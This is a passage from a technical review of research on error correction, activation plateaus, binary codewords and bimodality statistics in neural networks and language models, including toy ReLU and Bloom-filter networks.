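The proof compares the distributions of states that different strings produce. If two strings give nearly the same distribution, no further input can make the system reliably accept one and reject the other, so a machine can treat both as the same state. Smooth noise in a bounded region allows only finitely many clearly different distributions. Maass and Orponen also prove a partial converse, that for every regular language there is some level of bounded noise under which a recurrent network can recognise it without mistakes.

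Casey (1996), in *The Dynamics of Discrete-Time Computation*, had already claimed the finite-state result for networks that never make mistakes under noise of limited size. In such networks, states that lead to different answers must lie in regions that don't overlap. Maass and Orponen found that the proof was wrong because it assumed that a bounded, closed set can contain only finitely many separate regions. (The intervals from 1/3 to 1/2, 1/5 to 1/4, 1/7 to 1/6 and so on all fit between 0 and 1.) Casey (1998) published a corrected proof in *Correction to Proof That Recurrent Neural Networks Can Robustly Recognize Only Regular Languages*. Unlike Casey's result, Maass and Orponen's covers Gaussian noise, which can carry any state to any other and so makes perfect reliability impossible.

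These theorems limit what a noisy network can compute, but they barely constrain what its activations look like. For example, 1,024 joint states could come from ten neurons with two levels each or five neurons with four levels each. The activations don't have to cluster, since each state of the finite machine corresponds to a set of distributions, and the distributions for different states may overlap. The limit matters most when a value has to last indefinitely, whereas a network with 48 layers can tolerate some drift.

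### Grid codes for continuous values

Some ways of spreading a continuous value over several neurons can protect it much better than averaging does. The idea comes from grid cells, which are neurons in the mammalian brain that fire at regularly spaced locations as an animal moves. Different groups of these cells have different spacings. A grid code represents a position x by its phases, which are the fractional parts of x/λ₁, x/λ₂ and so on, where each λ is the spacing of one group.

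A grid code with spacings of 3, 4 and 5 can represent any real number x from 0 to 60. Each phase repeats many times in that range, but the combination of all three repeats only after 60. If each phase has noise with a standard deviation of 0.02, the best estimate of x is typically off by about 0.04. If three neurons each carried x/60 with the same noise, their average would give an estimate that is typically off by about 0.7, an error 16 times as large. However, the grid code has a small risk of very large errors, because noise can make the phases look like those of a distant position. This happens in fewer than one in 100,000 readings at a noise level of 0.02, but in about 3% of readings at 0.04.

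A layer could clean up the phases by decoding x and encoding it again, but the error of 0.04 would remain. Over 48 layers, these errors would add up to about 0.3, or 0.5% of the range, with the grid code, compared with 8% for the three plain copies. Zlokapa and colleagues prevent this buildup by restricting x to a discrete set of values, so that decoding also rounds. They use this method to build reliable Boolean circuits from noisy neurons. Even then, the individual phases are spread almost evenly between 0 and 1, so a histogram of a single phase would have no gap. The phase's exact value would also matter, although the code as a whole resists noise very well.

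### Plateaus in trained language models

If a trained model rounds, small changes to its residual stream should fade in later layers. Heimersheim and Mendel (2024), in *Interim research report*, tested this on the language model GPT-2 small. Near the start of the network, they rotated the last token's residual vector in random directions, keeping its length fixed, and measured how much the model's predictions changed. The predictions barely changed until the rotation reached about 40°, which moves the vector by 68% of its length. As a control, they started from random vectors with the same mean and covariance as real ones and found no such plateau.

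In *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024) gradually changed one prompt's activation into another's along a straight line. They did this for 1,000 pairs of unrelated prompts, using OLMo and Qwen2 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. The model's output typically stayed almost constant at first, changed sharply in the middle, and then stayed almost constant again. In untrained networks the output changed at a nearly steady rate, so the flat regions must come from training. The boundaries between these regions became sharper with more training and in larger models. Several other model families gave similar results, but Gemma did not.

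The flat regions are much larger than the regions where every neuron keeps its sign. The path between two prompts usually crossed one boundary between flat regions, while hundreds or thousands of the units that gate the last MLP layer changed sign. Many different on/off patterns may therefore lead to nearly the same output. This is compatible with a binary code, which requires only that equal patterns give equal outputs, but the rounding then applies to the state of the whole layer and not necessarily to each neuron.

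The rounding also appears to be gradual. *Activation plateaus* (Shinkle and Heimersheim, 2025) found that each successive layer of GPT-2 Large flattened the plateaus a little more. Freezing the MLP outputs removed the plateaus, while freezing the attention layers had little effect. We would expect these results if each MLP moved values part of the way towards a stable point. But some pairs of prompts showed no plateau.

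The newest results come from Llama, OLMo and Qwen models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. In *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*, Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026) rotated activations through a full circle and measured how fast the output of a later layer changed. They usually found a barrier, a zone where the output changed quickly, between two real activations. They also built artificial activations, either by shuffling the values of each coordinate among real activations or by drawing from a Gaussian with the same mean and covariance as the real ones. Pairs of these usually had no barrier between them. Given one real pair and one artificial pair, choosing the pair with the higher barrier would identify the real one 94% to 99.6% of the time, depending on the model and the type of artificial activation.

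The artificial activations did lie in flat regions of their own, so a flat region around a single point is weaker evidence of error correction than the GPT-2 control suggested. Finlayson and colleagues also tested whether the regions affect behaviour. They pushed activations from English text along a direction that makes Llama write Chinese, sizing each push to end in the middle of the next flat region. On web text, 6.6% of the output was still not Chinese, a small improvement on the 8.2% for the best push of a fixed size.

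### Do the plateaus come from correcting features?

The theory of computing in superposition predicts, more specifically, that a network should suppress mixtures of many small errors but still respond to a push along one true feature. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) tested this in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs* by perturbing activations along each direction in a pair and along mixtures of the two. They summarised the results with an exponent p. If only the total size of a push matters, p = 2. If each direction has its own threshold, p is infinite, and an even mixture of two equally sensitive directions has to be 41% larger than a push along one of them to have the same effect.

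For directions built from contrasting prompts, such as "He ran home" and "She ran home", the median p was 2.30 in Gemma-2-9B, compared with about 2 for random directions and other controls. The difference also appeared in five other models, and it shrank steadily as the researchers rotated the directions away from the candidate features. But at p = 2.3, an even mixture has to be only about 5% larger, which is much closer to what we would expect if features got no special treatment than if they had separate thresholds. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim argue that the true value is probably higher, because their directions only approximate the model's features. In a toy network with known features, p was 3 to 3.4 for the true directions and fell to 2.3 to 2.6 for directions that were moderately wrong. However, when the researchers searched for directions with high p in preliminary experiments,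 they found some that did not otherwise behave like features.

*Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (Giglemiani, Petrova et al., 2024) found evidence against the idea that GPT-2 rounds each feature separately. The researchers built artificial activations from the features of a sparse autoencoder, matching real activations in how strongly the features were active, how common they were and how much they overlapped. If the model rounded each feature on its own, the artificial activations should have been about as stable as real ones, but their plateaus were weaker. Either the model also depends on which features occur together, or the autoencoder's features aren't the ones the model uses.

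Plateaus could also arise without interference. One reader commenting on the GPT-2 results argued that they would occur even without superposition, if the model represents features as directions and predicts correctly. Training rewards a model for distinguishing contexts that call for different next words, and this alone could stretch the space between them. Shinkle and Heimersheim cite earlier work in which image classifiers magnified the areas near their decision boundaries. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim suggest that real activations may lie on a curved surface within the larger space, and that the model may push nearby points back onto it. Such a network would correct errors that move activations off the surface but preserve continuous differences along it, as a grid code does.

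A comparison of similar prompts by Janiak and colleagues fits this last possibility. When two prompts ended in near-synonyms, such as "breathtaking" and "spectacular", the output of the smallest Qwen2 model changed at a nearly steady rate from one to the other, with no jump. Janiak and colleagues take this to mean that both prompts lie in the same stable region. If so, position within the region still affected the output, so the model had not rounded away the difference between the prompts.

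## Small trained networks that give each feature a binary codeword

Researchers choose the features when they train a small network on an artificial task, so they can see in the weights how the network encodes each one, without having to estimate feature directions as they do in a language model. In two such networks from 2026, training gave each feature a binary codeword, meaning a set of neurons that switch on for that feature.

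### Computing 100 ReLUs with 50 neurons

The first network has no biases and connects 100 inputs to 100 outputs through one layer of 50 ReLU neurons. Each output should equal the ReLU of the matching input. Each input is 0 with probability 98% and otherwise a random number between −1 and 1, so on average two inputs are nonzero. Giving each feature its own neuron would take 100 neurons, so the network can compute all 100 outputs only if features share neurons.

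In *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues (2025) found that an earlier version of this network, which had seemed to do that already, owed its success to a noisy residual connection. The connection carried the input past the neurons and in effect changed the target from ReLU(x) to ReLU(x) + Mx, where the matrix M mixes the inputs together. When they removed M, the network's advantage over simpler solutions disappeared.

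Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Compressed Computation under L^4 Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*, therefore dropped the residual connection. They also trained the network to minimise the average fourth power of its errors. It then computed all 100 ReLUs about equally well, whereas with the usual squared error it computed 50 perfectly and ignored the other 50.

The 5,000 weights from inputs to neurons fall into two separate groups. Most are slightly negative, with a mean of −0.02 and a standard deviation of 0.01. About one in nine is large and positive, with a mean of 0.34 and a standard deviation of 0.06. An input's codeword is the set of neurons to which it has large weights. Each codeword contains 5 to 7 neurons, and each neuron belongs to 10 to 12 codewords.

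Suppose only input 7 is active, with a value of 0.6. Each neuron in its codeword receives about 0.34 × 0.6 ≈ 0.2. Every other neuron receives about −0.02 × 0.6 = −0.012, which the ReLU turns into 0. A second set of weights, the decoder, reads each feature from essentially the same neurons that encode it. Output 7 is about 0.49 rather than 0.6 because the network shrinks all its outputs by about 19%, which reduces interference in the outputs of absent features.

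If input 7 is −0.6 instead, the signs reverse, so the codeword neurons switch off and the other neurons each output about 0.012. In a sign code, more than 40 neurons would be on, although the correct output is 0.

### Describing the network with three numbers

To test how much of the network they had explained, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim kept only the list of codewords and rebuilt all 10,000 weights from three numbers. One number replaced every large input weight, one replaced every small input weight, and the third set the overall scale of the decoder. The rest of the decoder followed from the input weights: they used the pseudoinverse, the matrix that comes closest to undoing another matrix. The rebuilt network had 1.13 times the loss of the trained one. Variations on this test show where the remaining 13% comes from:

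| Input weights | Decoder | Loss relative to the trained network |
|---|---|---|
| Trained codewords, two values | scaled pseudoinverse | 1.13 |
| Trained codewords, two values | trained separately | 1.06 |
| Trained codewords, each weight fitted freely | scaled pseudoinverse | 1.05 |
| Designed codewords with small, even overlaps | scaled pseudoinverse | 1.12 |
| Random codewords | scaled pseudoinverse | 1.90 |
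| One neuron each for 50 features, none for the rest | exact | about 28 |

The choice of codewords hardly matters as long as they overlap little. In the best designed code, each feature uses five neurons and ten features share each neuron. Each neuron therefore creates 45 overlaps between pairs of features, for a total of 2,250 overlaps among 4,950 pairs. Some pairs have to share a neuron, but in the best arrangement no pair shares several, because raising errors to the fourth power gives the largest ones the most weight.

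The exact sizes of the large weights are harder to explain. They vary by about 17% around their mean, and making them equal increases the loss. Neurons that serve more features tend to have smaller weights, which accounts for about two thirds of the variance. But when the researchers fitted the weights of a designed code, in which every neuron serves equally many features, the weights still varied by about 15%.

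### What the codeword and the magnitudes each determine

For every pair of features with codewords of the same length, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim also moved the activations produced by one feature onto the other feature's neurons. The second feature's output was always the largest. The set of active neurons therefore determines which of the decoder's outputs is largest, at least when one feature is active at a time.

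This test is easier to pass than it may seem because the large weights are all similar, so each swap replaces one set of nearly equal activations with another. The test would have failed only if the decoder relied on a particular profile of values across each codeword. It also checks only which output is largest, not how large it is.

The size of the output depends on the magnitudes of the hidden activations. The decoder is linear, so doubling every hidden activation doubles every output and leaves the on/off pattern unchanged. One could tell from the codeword alone that input 7 is positive, but not whether it is 0.2 or 0.9. This is a mixed code, like the earlier example in which the next layer computed A − B to get an animal's species and size.

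The activations don't have a gap either. Positive inputs take every value from 0 to 1, so the activations they produce in their codeword neurons range continuously from 0 to about 0.34. Only the weights fall into two groups, so a histogram of this network's activations would not reveal its codewords.

### Why squared error gives a different solution

Under squared error, an error of 1 on one feature adds as much to the loss as errors of 0.1 on 100 features. Under the fourth power, it adds 100 times as much. The fourth power therefore greatly raises the penalty for ignoring a feature relative to the penalty for small errors on every feature. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim also tried exponents of 2.5, 3, 6 and 8, and each gave a network that handled all features about equally well.

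In a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, Linda and Phil worked out why squared error gives no push towards superposition. In their simplest case, a layer of two neurons has to represent three features, exactly one of which is active at a time with a value of 1. A linear readout then estimates all three. The layer could ignore one feature, make two features share a neuron, or place the three features 120° apart in the plane. With the best readout for each arrangement, all three have the same squared error. Repeating the calculation with fourth powers breaks the tie:

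| Arrangement | Average squared error | Average fourth-power error |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore one feature | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| Two features share a neuron | 0.333 | 0.083 |
| Three directions 120° apart | 0.333 | 0.037 |

(Each figure adds up the errors of the three outputs.)

Linda and Phil suspected, but did not prove, that the tie extends to every arrangement that uses all the neurons, if only one feature is active at a time. It does, because with T features and D neurons, encoding followed by the best linear readout projects the T-dimensional feature space onto a D-dimensional subspace. Every such projection has an average squared error of (T − D)/T.

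When two solutions have the same loss, smaller effects determine which one the network learns. In the network with 100 ReLUs, a neuron used for only one feature computes that feature's ReLU exactly, whatever else is active, while a shared neuron has interference whenever two of its features are active together. This difference may be enough to favour ignoring half the features. The tie in loss also depends on the readout being linear. The toy models of Elhage and colleagues learned superposition with a form of squared error because a ReLU after the readout removed small interference.

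*Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó, 2026) reports a similar contrast across 400 small networks. It compares the interference left after the best linear readout with the theoretical minimum for that number of features and neurons. The interference was 19 to 32 times the minimum with squared error, and 1.0002 times the minimum with the fourth power of the error. But random directions come just as close to the minimum, so reaching it doesn't require a special arrangement. This agrees with the finding that designed codewords work about as well as learned ones.

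This explains why features share neurons, but not why the weights take two values. For example, the three directions 120° apart also share neurons, but their coordinates take several different values. The ReLU is probably part of the reason. A positive weight outside the codeword would switch on an extra neuron whenever the feature is positive, while a slightly negative weight keeps that neuron off. However, this doesn't explain why the large weights are all so similar.

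### A network that resembles a Bloom filter

The second network, from *Neural Networks learn Bloom Filters* (Gibson, 2026), performs a simplified version of a language model's last step. In GPT-2 small, that step turns a vector of 768 numbers into probabilities for about 50,000 tokens. Gibson's network receives a randomly weighted sum of vectors for a few tokens, chosen at random from a vocabulary of more than 4,000. It has to give those tokens equal probability, whatever their weights, and all other tokens zero probability.

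A Bloom filter is a compact way to store a set of items in a row of bits, which all start at 0. A fixed rule, called a hash, assigns each possible item a few positions in the row. To add an item, the filter sets the bits at those positions to 1. To check whether an item is in the set, it looks at the same positions and answers yes if they all contain 1. It never misses an item that is in the set, but it sometimes accepts one that isn't, because other items happen to have filled all its positions. With m bits, h positions per item and k stored items, the probability of such a false positive is about

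(1 − e^(−hk/m))^h.

With 100 bits, 14 positions per item and 5 stored items, the chance that a given absent item is a false positive is about 7 in 100,000. In a vocabulary of 4,000 tokens, roughly a quarter of all sets would have at least one false positive. With 200 bits and 28 positions per item, only about one set in 50,000 would. The width needed for a given error rate therefore grows only with the logarithm of 1/error, whereas with ordinary superposition it grows as a power of 1/error.

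Gibson's hand-built version has one residual layer, which adds the output of its neurons to its input:

1. Each token's vector contains 1 at the positions in its hash and 0 elsewhere.
2. The input is the weighted sum of the chosen tokens' vectors. If every weight is at least 1, each position that some chosen token uses contains at least 1, and every other position contains 0.
3. For each position x, one neuron computes ReLU(x − 1), and the layer subtracts the result from x. A position containing 3.2 ends up at 3.2 − 2.2 = 1, and a position containing 0 stays at 0.
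4. Each token's score is a constant multiplied by the number of its positions that now contain 1. All the chosen tokens get the highest possible score.

A softmax then turns the scores into probabilities, making each token's probability proportional to the exponential of its score. If the constant is 5, a token with one position missing gets e⁻⁵, or about 0.7%, of a chosen token's probability.

The trained network looks much like this. Its weights from tokens to neurons fall into two groups, as do its weights from neurons to the tokens' scores. The weights to the scores are negative exactly where the weights from the tokens are positive, as the subtraction in step 3 requires. Values at the positions in use vary widely before the layer acts and lie in a narrow range afterwards.

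Its mistakes also resemble those of a Bloom filter. Usually the chosen tokens share almost all the probability, but in rare cases an unchosen token gets about the same share as each of them. In the cases that Gibson checked, this happened only if the chosen tokens covered the unchosen token's entire hash. Tokens with one position uncovered received much smaller probabilities, which were similar to one another. These false positives are less likely when the chosen tokens' hashes overlap more, because together they fill fewer positions, whereas overlap between active features is usually harmful in superposition.

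In the hand-built version, the state after step 3 is a binary code because the scores depend only on which positions contain 1. The neurons' activations, however, are graded. The neuron in step 3 has to output 2.2 to reduce 3.2 to exactly 1, so replacing its activation with a standard "on" value would spoil the result. An experimenter would therefore have to binarise the sum after the layer, not the neurons, to conclude that the code is binary.

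The task requires much of this binariness, because the correct output doesn't depend on the weights in the sum. Gibson also trained a network on a harder task, in which the chosen tokens should get unequal probabilities, and found an identical hidden layer. This suggests that the binary part determines which tokens are possible and something else adjusts their probabilities.

Gibson's explanation of the trained network is incomplete. The positive weights vary in size, whereas the hand-built version uses a single value. This variation needn't affect the detection of which positions are in use, but it should make the chosen tokens' scores differ more than they do. When Gibson estimated each score from its largest terms, the estimates were roughly equal, but not close enough to explain the network's nearly uniform probabilities. It is also unknown whether the network's hashes have the density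 that Bloom filter theory recommends. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim point out that nearly the same things remain unexplained in both networks, including why the large weights are uneven and why the trained versions outperform the designed ones.

### Other small networks with binary structure

Two-valued weights can give long codewords. In *Compressed Computation*, Newgas (2025) trained a network on the Universal-AND problem, which is to compute the AND of every pair of inputs when few inputs are active. Hänni and colleagues designed their sparse construction for this operation, but the network learned a dense circuit, in which the input weights take two values and every neuron contributes to every output. Newgas also reported this difference in a forum version, *Computational Superposition in a Toy Model of the U-AND Problem*.

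A simplified circuit shows how dense two-valued weights can compute an AND. Each input has a random weight of +1 or −1 to every neuron. If inputs i and j are both on, a quarter of the neurons have two positive weights and output 2, and the rest output 0. The readout for the AND of i and j multiplies each neuron's activation by the product of its weights from i and j, then averages over all neurons. The result is about 0.5 if both inputs are on. If only one is on, positive and negative terms cancel and the result is about 0, with a random error of typically 0.02 to 0.03 for 1,000 neurons. One active input switches on about half the neurons in this circuit, compared with about 11% in the network that computes ReLUs.

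Adler, Alistarh and Shavit (2025) propose a more general account in *Towards Combinatorial Interpretability of Neural Computation*. Under their hypothesis, feature channel coding, a network computes a feature such as "x₁ AND x₂" on a set of neurons called its channel. Both inputs have positive weights to these neurons. Different channels overlap, which causes interference. The codeword here belongs to a computation and the inputs it combines, so an input that takes part in several ANDs may need several channels. Adler and colleagues found such channels in small trained networks by sorting the weights by sign, without using activations. Their method treats weights of 0.1 and 0.9 alike because both are positive, so it can find a channel even when the weights don't form two clusters. Finding a channel this way is therefore weaker evidence of a binary code than the histograms of the two networks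 above.

Designers can also impose a binary code directly. Sbailò and Ghiringhelli (2023), in *Emergence of Latent Binary Encoding in Deep Neural Network Classifiers*, added a linear layer before a classifier's output, with an extra loss that grows as the exponential of the squared activations. The classification loss pushes different classes apart, and the extra loss limits how far apart they can get. For a vector of fixed length, the sum of exp(x²) over its coordinates is smallest when all the coordinates have the same magnitude, so the network can separate the classes with the least extra loss by placing them at corners of a cube, where each coordinate is either +a or −a.

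In this network, the activations themselves take only two values, unlike those of the first network. Sbailò and Ghiringhelli also report better classification accuracy, so a binary layer need not make a classifier worse. But the added loss produced the code, and the output is a class label, which has no magnitude to preserve. The experiment therefore doesn't indicate that ordinary training would produce a binary code.

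### How far the results extend to large models

The two networks from 2026 learned their codes through ordinary gradient training, on different tasks and with different losses, so training can at least find such codes easily. The network that computes ReLUs also kept its code when Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim made it more like a language model by representing each input as a random direction in a 1,000-dimensional space. Codewords again had 5 to 7 neurons, and swapping them worked in 99.9% of cases. In this version, the two groups of weights appear only after the raw weights are multiplied by the feature directions, so a histogram of a language model's raw weights could miss such a code.

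It is less certain whether larger networks use codewords. A version with 1,000 features and 500 neurons also spread its errors evenly across features, but the researchers did not check it for codewords. Both networks have only one hidden layer, so neither can show whether training would produce the error-correcting layers that Hänni and colleagues designed for deeper networks.

The artificial features are also independent and equally common, whereas a language model's features differ greatly in frequency and often occur together. Borobia and colleagues measured 40 sets of directions from released models, mostly sparse autoencoder features. Even with the best linear readout, their interference was 0.6% to 20% above the theoretical minimum, and every set had more interference than the same number of random directions in the same dimension. Autoencoders trained on a model with random weights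 came within 0.7% of the minimum, so the excess interference comes mainly from what the models learned. A code with equal codewords and evenly shared neurons may be a good solution only when all features matter equally.

The training objective matters too. Language models are trained to assign probabilities to tokens, which is closer to Gibson's task than to minimizing a fourth-power loss. But the next token is rarely a uniform choice among a few candidates, and Gibson stresses that there is no evidence that language models use Bloom filters at their output.

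Balogh (2026), in *The Anxiety of Influence*, identified attention heads in GPT-2 and Pythia models that detect whether a token has already appeared in the text. Two heads in GPT-2 small wrongly detected a repeat at most 4% of the time, even after 180 different tokens. These heads work with vectors of 64 numbers, and a 64-bit Bloom filter would be wrong about 94% of the time after that many tokens, so the heads can't be using each number as a single bit in a shared filter. An attention head can compare the current token with each earlier one separately, so it doesn't need to compress them all into one set of bits. A third head is a better candidate for a Bloom filter because its errors increased with the number of tokens much as a Bloom filter's do, but an error curve alone can't establish that its code is binary.

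## Measuring whether activations separate into near-zero and large values

An investigator can check for separation without intervening on the network, by recording one unit's activation on many inputs and plotting a histogram. If the activations separate, the histogram has two peaks with few values between them.

### A spike at zero is not a gap

A histogram of ReLU activations usually has a tall spike at zero and a spread of positive values, which is easy to mistake for two groups. Compare two neurons. The first has a pre-activation z that follows a single Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The second has a z that comes from a Gaussian with mean −3 on half its inputs and from one with mean 3 on the rest, again with standard deviation 1. After the ReLU, both neurons output exactly 0 half the time. Only their positive activations differ:

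| Positive activation, as a multiple of the neuron's average positive activation | One Gaussian | Two humps |
|---|---|---|
| below 0.25 | 15.8% | 1.2% |
| 0.25 to 0.5 | 15.2% | 5.5% |
| 0.5 to 0.75 | 14.0% | 16.0% |
| 0.75 to 1 | 12.5% | 27.3% |
| 1 to 1.25 | 10.6% | 27.3% |
| above 1.25 | 31.9% | 22.7% |

The first neuron's positive activations are most common just above zero, so there is no gap. The spike at zero appears only because ReLU turns every negative sum into zero. A histogram of z, the sum before ReLU is applied, has one hump for the first neuron and two for the second.

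GELU creates a different artefact. It squeezes all negative sums into the range from −0.17 to 0, and many of them end up near the bottom. If z is a standard Gaussian, about 18% of all outputs fall between −0.17 and −0.15.

If a unit is on for 1% of tokens, the hump of large values in its histogram is nearly invisible unless the counts are on a logarithmic scale. Using a logarithmic scale for the activations is riskier because it drops the zeros and stretches the region next to them. The positive half of a standard Gaussian, for example, peaks at 1 on this scale and appears to have a gap below the peak.

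### Three tests for two humps

A language model has too many neurons to inspect one by one, so researchers use summary statistics. The simplest is the bimodality coefficient:

BC = (g² + 1) / (k + 3(n − 1)²/((n − 2)(n − 3)))

Here n is the number of values, g is their skewness (a measure of asymmetry) and k is their excess kurtosis (roughly, how heavy the tails are compared with a Gaussian's). A uniform distribution gives 5/9 ≈ 0.556, and researchers usually take a higher value as a sign of two peaks.

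Hartigan's dip statistic instead measures how far the data are from the nearest distribution with one hump:

D = min over U of max over x of |F(x) − U(x)|

F(x) is the share of values at or below x, and U can be the corresponding function for any one-humped distribution. For very large samples, the two statistics give:

| Distribution | Bimodality coefficient | Dip |
|---|---|---|
| One Gaussian, before ReLU | 0.33 | 0 |
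| One Gaussian, after ReLU | 0.68 | 0 |
| Two equal humps, before ReLU | 0.72 | 0.09 |
| Two equal humps, after ReLU | 0.71 | 0.07 |
| Two humps before ReLU, the upper one holding 1% of values | 0.29 | 0.001 |

(In the last row, the humps are also six standard deviations apart.)

The bimodality coefficient gives both false positives and false negatives here. It is well above the 0.555 threshold for the rectified Gaussian, which has no gap, and well below it for a neuron that is rarely on but has clearly separated activations. In *Good things peak in pairs*, Pfister, Schwarz and colleagues (2013) give an example of the first error, in which a skewed distribution with one hump scored higher than a similar one with two. They recommend using the coefficient together with the dip test, and looking at the histogram when the two disagree.

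A spike at zero doesn't by itself make the dip test reject a single mode, because a one-humped distribution can have a spike as its peak. However, the test needs many samples to detect a rare state. With 200 values, the dip has to exceed 0.037 to be significant at the 5% level, and this threshold shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of the sample size. Detecting two modes in the neuron in the last row would therefore take roughly a quarter of a million tokens.

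Large samples cause the opposite problem, since even a shallow valley becomes significant. *Analyzing the fine structure of distributions* simulated 31,000 values split equally between two Gaussians, and the dip test usually became significant once their means were about 2.4 standard deviations apart. At that distance, the density midway between the means is still 91% of its peak, compared with 2% at six standard deviations. An investigator should therefore report the valley's depth as well as the p-value. Rounding can also produce a significant result. When a million values from a single Gaussian are stored in bfloat16, they form enough tiny clusters for the test to reject a single peak.

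The third method fits a mixture of two Gaussians,

p(x) = w·N(x; μ₁, σ₁) + (1 − w)·N(x; μ₂, σ₂),

where N is the Gaussian density and w is the share of values in the first component. The investigator then compares the fit with that of a single Gaussian, using the Bayesian information criterion, BIC = q ln n − 2 ln L. L is the likelihood of the data, and q is the number of fitted parameters, which is 5 for the mixture and 2 for the single Gaussian. Lower is better. *KitBase Expanded*, a study of rice mutants, used this method alongside the bimodality coefficient to analyse the sizes of DNA deletions, and took a difference of more than 10 as strong evidence for two components.

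But a mixture of two components may still have a single hump. If the components have equal weights and widths, the mixture has two humps only when their means are more than two standard deviations apart. Two Gaussians will also fit a single skewed or heavy-tailed hump better than one Gaussian does. With a million activations, an average log-likelihood gain of 0.000026 per value is enough to pass the threshold of 10. Fitting the mixture after a ReLU fails because one component can shrink onto the exact zeros and increase the likelihood without limit.

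These differences can greatly change how many distributions count as bimodal. *Comparison of scores for bimodality of gene expression distributions* applied several measures to 22,283 genes. The dip test rejected the hypothesis of a single hump for 8 of them, while an index based on a mixture fit exceeded its recommended cutoff for 1,596.

### Choosing a threshold

If a unit's activations form two humps, the threshold belongs in the valley between them, and its exact position should hardly matter. Repeating the analysis at many thresholds tests this. For the two-humped neuron above, moving the threshold on z from −1 to 1 changes the share of inputs that count as on from 51% to 49%. For a single Gaussian with the same overall standard deviation, the same move lowers the share from 62% to 38%, so any result about the on/off pattern may depend on the choice of threshold.

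Zero is the most common threshold, but often not a good one. Szatkowski, Będkowski and colleagues (2025) point out in *Universal Properties of Activation Sparsity in Modern Large Language Models* that methods that rely on exact zeros don't carry over directly to modern language models. *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2026) criticises a method that counts a neuron as active for a language whenever its activation is positive, because this discards the negative values and the shape of the distribution. Selecting neurons whose activation distributions overlap least between languages worked better. Removing them did up to 4.9 times as much damage per neuron to the model's performance in the target language.

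Each unit also needs its own threshold. If one neuron rises to 0.5 when it is on and another varies between 0 and 1 when it is off, no single threshold suits both. For sparse autoencoders, the right threshold may depend on the autoencoder as well as on the model. *Sparse but Wrong* (2025) compares BatchTopK, which applies one cutoff to all features, with JumpReLU, which learns a cutoff for each. The BatchTopK cutoff was much higher. As more features were allowed to be active, it fell and the JumpReLU cutoffs rose. A nonzero coefficient may not be a useful definition of "on" either, because many features are interpretable only when they are strongly active (Shabalin and Belrose, *Binary Sparse Coding for Interpretability*, 2025).

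If an investigator measures magnitudes from the threshold, raising it shrinks true signals as well as removing false ones, as in the earlier example of a ReLU with a negative bias. The investigator can avoid this by using one number to decide whether a unit is on and another as the zero point for its magnitude, as Rajamanoharan and colleagues do in their gated autoencoders.

### How pooling creates and hides humps

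Combining the activations of several neurons in one histogram can produce a gap that none of them has. If one neuron's values follow a Gaussian around 0 and another's follow a Gaussian around 6, both with a standard deviation of 1, the pooled histogram has two separate peaks. Pooling can also hide real gaps. Suppose each of ten neurons is always either near 0 or near its own "on" value, which is 1 for the first neuron, 2 for the second and so on up to 10. The pooled values are spread across the whole range, because the "on" values of the other neurons fill the wide gap in the tenth neuron's values.

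Pooling different kinds of input has the same effects. In *Neurons Speak in Ranges*, Haider, Rizwan and colleagues (2025) recorded hidden-state coordinates in Llama-3.2-3B, GPT-2 and other models while the models processed labelled texts, such as news articles on four topics. Within a topic, each coordinate's values were roughly Gaussian, and in the coordinates most strongly associated with a topic, the means differed clearly between topics. A histogram over all the articles could therefore have one broad hump or several, depending on the mix of topics.

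Their main test for a Gaussian shape is lenient. It allows the cumulative distribution to differ from a Gaussian's by up to 10 percentage points, so two equal humps 3.5 standard deviations apart would pass. The average kurtosis is stronger evidence against two equal humps. It was between 3.2 and 4.0 in Llama, compared with 3 for a Gaussian and less than 3 for two equal humps.

Even restricting the data to one token may not be enough. *Structural Inference* (2025) found two clusters of values for the token "/" at one attention head of a small language model, and one cluster consisted of slashes in web addresses. The values were susceptibilities, which describe how part of the model responds to changes in the data, but activations could also split by context.

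### Comparing with an untrained network

An untrained network with the same architecture shows how much of a distribution comes from the design alone. Li, You and colleagues (2022), in *The Lazy Neuron Phenomenon*, found that about 50% of the MLP activations in T5-Base, a language model with ReLU neurons, were nonzero before training, as one would expect from random weights. After training, only 2.7% were nonzero. Training clearly changed the distribution, but it didn't necessarily create a gap between near-zero and large values.

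In their histograms of z for another model, BERT, the mean started at 0 and fell below it during training. Shifting a single Gaussian down by 1.93 standard deviations would leave 2.7% of its values positive. Of those positive values, 37% would be less than half their average, compared with 31% for the unshifted Gaussian, so they would be even more concentrated near zero. A network can therefore become very sparse without its activations separating into near-zero and large values. Sparsity also doesn't require meaningful categories. When Li and colleagues trained an image classifier on completely random labels, fewer than 10% of the neurons in each layer were active.

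The comparison should be made layer by layer because layers can differ even before training. *Uncovering Layer-Dependent Activation Sparsity Patterns in ReLU Transformers* (2024) found that higher layers used fewer of their neurons on the first batch of data, before training had any effect. For learned features, the control is a second sparse autoencoder trained on the untrained network's activations. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) found that such autoencoders often scored about as well as those for trained networks, both on reconstruction accuracy and on how well an automated system could explain their features.

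### Distributions in language models

Published measurements suggest that most neurons in language models have no gap. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues, 2024) measured z for the MLP neurons of GPT-2 models over 100 million tokens. Most neurons had a skewness of about 0 and a kurtosis of about 3, the same as a Gaussian.

The exceptions were neurons that had a close match in models trained from other random starting weights. In GPT-2 medium, 1,253 of the 98,304 neurons had such a match. Their z was usually negative but occasionally very positive, so they are the best candidates for on/off units. But skewness and kurtosis can't show whether their values have a gap. The rarely active neuron in the table of statistics has a skewness of 1.3 and a kurtosis of 9.6, while an exponential distribution, which has one hump and a long tail, has a skewness of 2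 and a kurtosis of 9.

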